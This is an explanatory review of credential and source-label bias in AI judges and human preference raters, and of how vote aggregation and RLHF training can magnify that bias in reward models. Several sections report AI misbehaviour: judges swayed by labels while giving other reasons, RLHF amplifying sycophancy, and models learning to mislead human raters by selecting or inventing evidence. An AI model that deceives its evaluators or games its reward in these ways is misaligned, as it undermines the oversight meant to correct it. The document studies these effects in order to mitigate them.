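Developers increasingly use language models as raters. These models, known as AI judges, are cheap enough to label a whole dataset or recheck one that people have labelled. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers also use the judges' verdicts as rewards in training. Nahar and colleagues propose using AI judges as a check on people who are swayed by an author's name. The proposal is attractive because models have no personal experience of relying on experts such as doctors, but they may have learned to defer to experts from human writing and ratings.

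### Expert, human, AI and unknown

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this with paired answers, as in preference labelling. They took 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a reason. A line below the texts attributed each to a human expert in the field, a human author, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels. For each pair of labels, the table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it carried the label listed first than when it carried the other.

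| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or AI | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| AI or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Because this design swaps which answer is attributed to the expert, the percentages can be converted into source parts. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was attributed to the expert and 44% when the other answer was. This gives a source part of 0.37, nearly twice the 0.2 assumed for the cardiologist. The 22-point shift in Gemini's verdicts on stories gives a source part of 0.57.

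The results suggest that AI judges favor sources in the order expert, human, AI, unknown, but the evidence for the top and bottom of that order is weak. Marioriyad and colleagues tested the expert label with one model on one dataset, and never against the human label. It ranks first because it produced a shift of 18 points against "unknown", compared with 7 for "human". Part of the 18 points may be a penalty for the other answer, since an "unknown source" may look suspicious. All four comparisons of AI with unknown pointed in the same direction, but each shift was five points or less, which can't be statistically significant with 100 pairs even if every changed verdict favored the AI label.

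The judges never mentioned a label in their reasons. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead, so a developer who checked the explanations for signs of deference would have found none.

Haverals and Martin gave their literary comparison to 13 AI models as well as to people, and the models reacted more strongly to the source labels. Reversing the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, which gives a source part of 0.72, compared with 0.28 for people. The effect was about as large when the labels were "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", so the claim of an award did not offset the AI label. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and reversing the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points. On this task, replacing human raters with AI judges would have made the source effect more than twice as large.

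### Small averages and large exceptions

Other experiments found much smaller shifts. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, told models that a proposed answer was their own, another model's or anonymous. On a seven-point reliability scale, the same text scored 0.105 points higher when labelled as the model's own than when labelled as another model's, averaged over 40 model versions. All 34 versions tested on wrong answers corrected every error under both labels, so the questions were too easy to show whether a label can make models less likely to correct a mistake.

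*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports shifts of 0.29 to 0.57 on a scale of the same length. Ten judges rated sets of story ingredients, a task with no correct answer, and all ten gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. The eight judges that used enough of the scale to be informative showed no overall preference for their own sets when the labels were removed and the scores were adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. This supports hiding the author's identity from AI judges, as one would from human judges.

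Neither experiment mentioned expertise, and neither did *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), which changed only the name of a file. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's own documents from 0 to 10. The filename was neutral, named a person or named an AI model. On average, naming an AI model lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12.

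Effects on single documents could be much larger than these averages. Claude's scores for one text differed by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename. Gemini scored "Document_from_Chen" 0.05 points below "Document_from_Sergey" on average, but the Chen label scored 0.35 points lower on one document and 0.24 points higher on another. Popov then repeated the test with 90 AI-written texts. Only about 18% of the label-related variance in Claude's scores was consistent from text to text, compared with about 63% for the other two judges. Subtracting Claude's average label effect from every score would therefore leave most of the distortion in place.

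### Why some judges seem immune

Nahar and colleagues' results look like an exception to these findings. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of the same news comments that people had rated. The labels had a small overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A human label had made people more lenient towards fallacies, but it did not have this effect on the models. The result held when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model it was an expert evaluator.

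In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about trust. Eight models rated 150 pairs of health questions and answers on a five-point scale. All eight gave an answer higher trust ratings when it was labeled "human" instead of "AI", and the difference was significant in most cases. Forty people also rated answers labeled "human" higher, by 0.13 points.

Both studies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference between older and newer models can't be the main explanation. The type of content being rated probably matters more. A judge can find a fallacy in the comment itself, but it can't tell from the text of a health answer alone whether to trust it, and literary style is partly a matter of taste. Human ratings followed a similar pattern in the medical experiments, where labels changed how reliable people found the advice but not how clear they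 found it. If this explanation is right, author labels influence an AI judge most when it can't check the content, which is also when a developer would most want a second opinion.

Newer AI judges are not reliably more resistant to source cues. The three that Popov tested were all released in 2026, and a filename still affected their judgments. Ye and colleagues tested six models and found that the more capable ones were not always more stable.

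How the text reaches the judge can also change the result. In a follow-up with one document, Popov found that putting Claude's name in the filename raised Claude's score by 0.69 points when the text arrived through one service. The name made no difference when Claude's own software supplied the text in the prompt, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when the judge opened the text as an uploaded file. One document can't show how common such reversals are, but it does show that test results from one setup may not apply in another.

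### Hedges and invented references

An answer's wording can still signal expertise after author labels are removed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges on 823 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the facts. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 93.3% of the time when neither answer had an added phrase. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered this to 88.3%, and adding an expression of certainty lowered it to 90.9%. For Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, a hedge lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

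The order is the same in the human preference data that Zhou and colleagues analysed, so an AI judge that ranks answers this way would tend to reinforce the human bias against hedging.

Giving AI judges the reference answer didn't always stop them from rejecting correct answers that were hedged. With the key, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers in plain wording but only 73.7% of them with hedges. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged ones. People with the same key were about 87% accurate whatever the wording. That comparison used only 100 questions and is weak evidence about raters without a key, but it suggests that people use a key better than some of these models did.

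The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to the weaker GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a drop of 1.57, almost eight times the value assumed for the cardiologist's credential. These models date from 2024, and the larger ones in the study were usually steadier, so current judges may well penalise hedges less.

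Invented references also changed verdicts. Ye and colleagues had a model make up a source and add it to one answer in each of 150 pairs, drawn from datasets built for preference training. The six judges kept their original verdict in 66% to 87% of cases. Some verdicts also change when a judge sees the same pair again, unaltered. Adding the fake reference changed more verdicts than repeating the comparison did, by about 24 per 100 for ChatGPT, 14 for GPT-4o, 5 for Claude 3.5 and 1 for GPT-4-Turbo. Made-up quotations and books had more influence than made-up web addresses.

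These figures count changed verdicts, not votes gained, so they can't be converted into a source part. In the cases that Ye and colleagues examined, the judges gave the citations as a reason for their choice. A judge's explanations may therefore show that it favors references, even though they don't show the effect of an author label.

### Deference that rises with rank

Does it matter to a model how senior the expert is? The best evidence comes from models that answer questions themselves. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without a hint. A wrong hint lowered its accuracy by these amounts:

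| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | 3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | 9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | 35.6 |

The hint was otherwise the same each time, so the differences are due to the title. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar gradient with trivia questions. Models followed a wrong answer least often when a note suggested it tentatively and most often when the note cited a "verified source". The "verified source" note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, all except Gemini-3.1-Pro.

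The studies make it plausible that "written by a cardiologist" would sway an AI judge more than "written by a medical student", but the 35.6-point figure can't be used to estimate how much, because the models were answering questions rather than judging pairs of answers. They saw an assertion with no argument to assess, and a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to defer to a physician. A judge has two complete answers to compare, and the label is only one of many things that could decide its vote.

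### Using an AI judge as a check

An AI judge that sees the same source cues as the raters is a poor standard for measuring their bias. Suppose the two beta-blocker answers are equally good, and the cardiologist label raises the log-odds of choosing an answer by 0.2 for people and by 0.37 for the judge, which is the figure for GPT-4o's reaction to "expert". People would choose the cardiologist's answer 55% of the time, and the judge would choose it 59% of the time. A developer who treated the judge as neutral would conclude that people slightly undervalue credentials.

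A more promising approach is to remove author labels and, where possible, credential claims from each pair before the judge sees it. If people prefer the cardiologist's answer more often than a judge who can't see the credential does, the pairs on which they disagree are worth sending to a physician. Disagreement alone wouldn't prove a source effect, since the judge may have missed something in the content.

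This use works only if the judge can assess the content, which is not guaranteed. In Nahar and colleagues' study, models rated sound comments 0.66 to 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.44 points for people who saw no label and only 0.49 for people who saw a human label. Models and people may use the scale differently, but by these figures, hiding the label from people worked at least as well as replacing people with models.

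Factual errors may be a bigger weakness for AI judges. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one important fact in each of a model's answers, and the model's score from an AI judge fell by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone cut the score by 96%. The judge was a small model from 2024, and newer judges should catch more errors, but a developer would want to test them on medical answers before relying on one to catch a wrong dose.

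Testing an AI judge for source effects is easier than testing people, because the developer can show it the same pair twice, with the credential on a different answer each time, and the first showing won't affect the second. If moving the credential changed 12 verdicts in 100 in favour of the credentialed answer and 2 against it, about 110 pairs would be enough to detect the effect, compared with the 400 votes per group needed to detect a similar shift in human raters. The pairs should cover many questions, since Popov's results show how much the effect can vary from text to text. Some should have the credential on a wrong answer, and the developer should repeat some unchanged to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

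The test also needs a first-person claim such as "As a cardiologist with 20 years of experience", because the experiments with AI judges described here put the author's name outside the text. It should use the same model version, instructions and file format as the real labelling, and the developer would have to rerun it whenever any of these changed.

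## From many votes to a trained model

A slight preference for credentials among individual raters can still matter after a developer combines thousands of votes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared bias, meaning an error that most raters make in the same direction, does not, and some common ways of combining votes enlarge it.

### Majority votes

Developers often ask several raters about the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Suppose again that each rater picks the cardiologist's answer 55% of the time when both answers are equally good, and that raters vote independently. The last column of the table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the majority's choices back into a source part.

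| Raters per pair | Majority picks the cardiologist's answer | Source part in the majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 25 | 69% | 0.81 |
| 101 | 84% | 1.69 |

A reward model trained on majority labels from 25 raters would give the credential four times the weight that any one rater gives it. Majority voting also magnifies small differences in quality by about the same factor, so the credential still makes up for roughly the same shortfall in quality. But the larger gaps between scores have a stronger effect later, when the developer trains the chat model.

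*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that a majority vote settles on the right label as the number of raters grows, provided raters are better than chance on average. A credential can make raters worse than chance. If the cardiologist's answer is worse by 0.1 and the credential adds 0.2, each rater picks the worse answer 52.5% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 raters picks it 94% of the time. Without the credential, the majority would pick it 6% of the time.

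Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree would reduce the influence of credentials but not eliminate it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering or down-weighting items with high disagreement as current practice. When two answers are equally good, five raters agree unanimously only about 7% of the time, so keeping only unanimous pairs would remove most of the pairs in which a credential could decide the outcome. In the few that remain, the raters choose the cardiologist's answer 73% of the time.

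Raters who share instructions or a background also tend to make the same mistakes on the same pairs, which makes extra votes less useful. The design effect used earlier for votes from one person also applies to different people's votes on the same pair. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. AI judges' votes seem to be even more correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of AI judges levels off at the equivalent of 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes as the developer adds more judges.

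Correlation between raters' votes doesn't by itself favour either answer. *Odds Law* proves that if the shared influences only add noise, majority voting still reaches the right label, but more slowly. But if those influences sometimes make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right, some errors persist however many people vote. A false credential could mislead lay raters in this way on a medical question they can't judge.

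### Averages and Bradley-Terry scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that developers differ on whether to preserve raters' disagreement or average it out. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all raters share. If a credential adds 0.2 points to each rater's score, the average will be 0.2 points too high whether there are five raters or 500.

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to every vote has the same result. Unlike a majority label, the fit treats a three-to-two vote as much weaker evidence than a five-to-zero vote, so it recovers a source part of 0.2 instead of an exaggerated one. More votes only make the estimate more precise. With 100 votes on equally good answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, and with 10,000 votes it would run from 0.16 to 0.24. A developer with the larger dataset could be nearly certain that raters prefer the cardiologist's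 answer, but would still not know whether the raters had good reason to.

The standard model also assumes that all raters judge the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews versions that give each rater a reliability parameter. This parameter usually multiplies the whole gap between two scores, so a rater with a high value responds more strongly to both content and credentials. It can't describe someone who judges content carefully but is easily impressed by a title.

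### Weighting raters by reliability

Dawid and Skene's more flexible method, published in 1979, estimates the right labels and the raters' reliability together. Huang, Zong and colleagues apply it to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). For each rater, they estimate a confusion matrix, which is a table of the probabilities that the rater votes for A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, when it is B and when it is a tie.

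Nobody knows the true preferences, so the method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current confusion matrices to calculate the probability of each possible true preference for every pair. It then provisionally treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates how often each rater agrees with them. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. A rater's reliability is the average probability of voting correctly across the three cases.

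The method works well if raters make unrelated mistakes, but it can give more weight to raters who share a mistake. Suppose five raters compare pairs of equally good answers, and one answer in each pair claims a credential. Three raters always choose the credentialed answer, while the other two ignore the credential and choose at random. The majority always favours the credentialed answer, so the method provisionally treats that answer as better. By that standard, the three swayed raters are right 100% of the time and the other two 50%. Those two then lose all their influence, because votes between two options that are right half the time carry no information.

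In a real dataset such pairs would probably be rare. If they made up a tenth of the data and all five raters were 80% accurate on the rest, the swayed raters would have an estimated reliability of about 82% and the others 77%, so the method would wrongly give the swayed raters slightly more weight. The method could also help the developer if credentialed answers were clearly worse and most raters noticed, because the swayed minority would then look unreliable and lose weight.

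*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a similar trade-off. When a few experts work among many people who answer at random, the Dawid-Skene method can find the experts, while a majority vote lets the random answers outweigh theirs. But when each rater is expert in only one type of item, the method can give most of the weight to one group and mislabel the items this group doesn't understand. A majority vote is safer in that case because it relies less on assumptions about raters.

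Credentials violate the assumption that raters' mistakes are independent once the right label is fixed. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that when raters share a hidden influence, methods that rely on this assumption can keep making avoidable errors no matter how many raters vote. In one of their three-rater examples, such a method gives the wrong label a probability near 1 even though it uses the exact accuracy of each rater.

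Balasubramanian and colleagues propose a model that estimates which judges tend to vote together and gives their agreement less weight. It did better than the older methods on three tasks with six AI judges. It would probably not remove a credential bias that all raters shared equally, because the raters would vote the same way if the credentialed answers were actually slightly better. Distinguishing bias from quality requires outside information, such as an expert's check or a swap experiment.

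Huang and colleagues add a second safeguard, which may reduce source effects more than the first. They give a pair less weight in training when reliable raters disagree about it. Raters usually split on equally good answers, so this safeguard reduces the weight of the pairs in which credentials matter most. But under their formula, even an evenly split pair keeps at least half of the maximum weight.

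### Removing inconsistent raters

Some developers go further and remove raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They measured each person's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme and across random sets of requests. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether the majority called it harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

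The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, so the flips were not just random noise. The choice of raters can change many labels and shift them in one direction. The filtered labels aren't necessarily better, because requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been drawing real distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

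The 18.6% isn't an estimate of a source effect, because the raters judged requests rather than pairs of answers and saw no source cues. Filtering for consistency might not reduce a source effect, since a rater who always chooses the cardiologist's answer is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in an unintended way.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could help, because people without a settled opinion may form one from whatever stands out, such as a credential. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person in PRISM who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If raters like this are also the most easily swayed by credentials, removing them would reduce the source effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

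A small change to the proposed consistency check would test whether a credential affects raters' votes. The proposal is to show raters 5% to 8% of items twice, and repeating 5% would add an estimated $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer could leave half of the repeated pairs unchanged and move the credential to the other answer in the rest. Raters who change their vote on unchanged pairs are inconsistent, while raters whose votes follow the credential are responding to the source.

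### How training magnifies a small reward

How far training enlarges a small reward depends on the penalty that keeps the chat model close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score / penalty weight) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a credential claim adds 0.2 to an answer's score, then

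odds of a credential claim after training = odds before × exp(0.2 / penalty weight)

Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers to medical questions claim a credential.

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with a credential claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 74% |

A preference that is barely visible in the votes can thus become the model's usual behaviour. The result also depends on how the developer combined the votes. With majority labels from five raters, the source part is 0.38 instead of 0.2, and a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise the share to 70% instead of 28%.

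The table assumes that the reward model has learned exactly 0.2 for the credential on every question, and that answers with and without credentials otherwise have the same range of scores. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible result, while real training often stops well short of it. Penalty weights are comparable only if the scores use the same scale, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues used a weight of 0.02 in one experiment, but their reward model's scores may not be on the Bradley-Terry scale of these examples. None of this applies to author labels, which aren't part of the reward model's input.

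### Which way training moves the model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which training makes a behaviour more common, without assuming that the behaviour always earns the same reward. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their first theorem expresses the change in how common a behaviour is as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, it tends to occur in those that training gives more weight. If training changes the model only slightly, the condition is that answers with the behaviour earn a higher average reward than answers without it.

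They then trace the scores back to the votes by taking every pair in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, and converting the vote shares into log-odds in favor of the agreeing answer. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. If the fit is imperfect, a positive average is still enough, provided that it is large compared with the error of the fit.

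The average has to use log-odds because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose credentialed answers win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% in the tenth, where their advice is dangerous. They win 54% of all votes, yet their average log-odds is about −0.09, so gentle training would make the model claim credentials slightly less often.

The theorem also applies to credential claims. Shapira and colleagues state the first part for any measurable behaviour. The second part discusses agreement, but its argument only needs two groups of answers that the starting model sometimes produces, so one can replace "agrees with the user" with "claims a credential". However, the average log-odds includes every difference between the two groups. If credentialed answers also tend to give more detail, training could make credential claims more common even if raters ignored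 the claims.

How much training changes a behaviour depends on how often the starting model already shows it. If the model never claims credentials, training has no such claims to reinforce. Training can change this behaviour much more when the model is playing a doctor, since some models in Diep's audit invented medical training when given that role.

The paper's measurements concern agreement with a user's wrong answer, and no comparable figure exists for credential claims. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

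### Where reward models and people disagree

Of the features on which researchers have compared reward models with people, jargon is the closest to a credential claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four public reward models on the pairs of rewritten answers described earlier. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in an average of 39.4% of cases across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for list formatting.

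A conflict rate near 50% is weaker evidence against the reward models than it seems. If people are almost evenly split on a pair, the majority of three votes is close to random, and any reward model would disagree with it about half the time. Comparing how often models and people chose the altered answer is more informative. Those rates differed by 20.5 percentage points on average, and the reward models chose jargon considerably more often than people did.

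The models' training data suggests a possible cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Attributing all of that preference to jargon gives a source part of 0.18, almost the same as the figure assumed for the cardiologist. But people liked jargon less when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated it from other features, so some of the preference may have come from better content in the more technical answers. A reward model could then learn to favour expert-sounding language even if the raters had rewarded only good advice.

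### Answers that became more convincing

Training on human approval may also teach a model to hide its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one of which they had trained on Chatbot Arena votes. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

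After training with the arena-based reward model, people approved of the answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to select favourable evidence or invent it. People also accepted wrong programs more often, by 18.3 percentage points.

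Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. They found that the original study's code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the stories at all. When they corrected both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

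The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. The missing text may not be the full explanation. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team argues that real raters also lack the time to check long sources, and says it withheld the story from the reward model to reproduce this.

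Both sides may be right about different kinds of question. A reward model without the story can reward only how convincing an argument sounds, like a lay rater judging an answer about beta-blockers. When the reward model had the story, being right was an effective way to earn a high score. This suggests that source cues are most dangerous in training when nobody in the process can check the content, though none of these experiments measured credential claims.

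### Counterfactual pairs and adjusted scores

It is best to prevent a source effect before collecting votes, but a developer with a biased dataset can still try to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by adding training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. Training on the extra pairs lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. For jargon, disagreement fell by 17.1 points. The models' scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

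The method overcorrected biases that were small to begin with. Conflict over list formatting rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. A developer should therefore measure a bias before trying to remove it. The number of extra pairs can be modest. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which discovers biases automatically and then uses a similar method on them, kept between 528 and 811 rewritten pairs for each of three reward models after a second check by GPT-4o.

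For credentials, the developer could add "As a cardiologist with 20 years of experience" to rejected answers. This would train the reward model to penalize such claims, which is reasonable when a chatbot invents a career. But the reward model should not also penalize an answer for accurately quoting a real cardiologist. To train it to ignore the claim, the developer would have to add the claim to chosen and rejected answers equally often.

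*Patterning in Practice* (2026) changes how much each existing pair counts in training. It estimates how giving a pair more weight would change the reward model's performance on a benchmark, then retrains with weights chosen to reduce reliance on surface cues. This avoids artificial rewrites, but it presumably needs a dataset with enough pairs in which the expert-sounding answer lost.

Another approach is to give the reward model explicit measurements, much as style control does for a leaderboard. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) added each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. This improved the prediction of raters' choices from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that better predicts biased votes also reproduces more of their bias. To remove the effect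 of credentials, the developer would have to estimate it separately and leave it out when scoring new answers. Even then, the part of the model that processes the text could still score an answer differently because it appears to come from a cardiologist.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a training objective that discourages the model's internal representation from carrying the unwanted information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects reward models after training for features a program can count, such as exclamation marks and bold text. This correction could also cover explicit credential claims.

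Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common. In the cardiologist example, the penalty is exactly 0.2, subtracted from the reward for every answer that claims a credential, and it would hold the share of such answers at 5%. A larger penalty would reduce the share further but could make the reward model less accurate. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a weak correction for length left most of the bias in place, and one that was too strong made the reward model much worse at recognising good answers. An intermediate setting reduced the bias and gave the best accuracy.

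### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can lead the chat model to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

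One likely reason is that hedges take up words, so a model trained to be brief drops them. A penalty on credential claims would not create the same pressure to be brief, and its side effect may be larger or smaller. The general concern still applies, because credentials, jargon, confident wording and citations can all make an answer sound expert. If the reward model gives higher scores for all four and the developer penalises only credentials, training can still increase the other three.

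The usual tests would miss this because they check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training leads the chat model to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on that fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the bias or removed something useful, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

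They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different chat models, and measuring what else changes. For medical advice, a developer could count credential claims, technical terms, hedges and citations in answers from before and after the correction, and have a physician check a sample. If "As a cardiologist" disappeared but the answers became more assertive and no more accurate, the correction would have replaced one sign of expertise with another.
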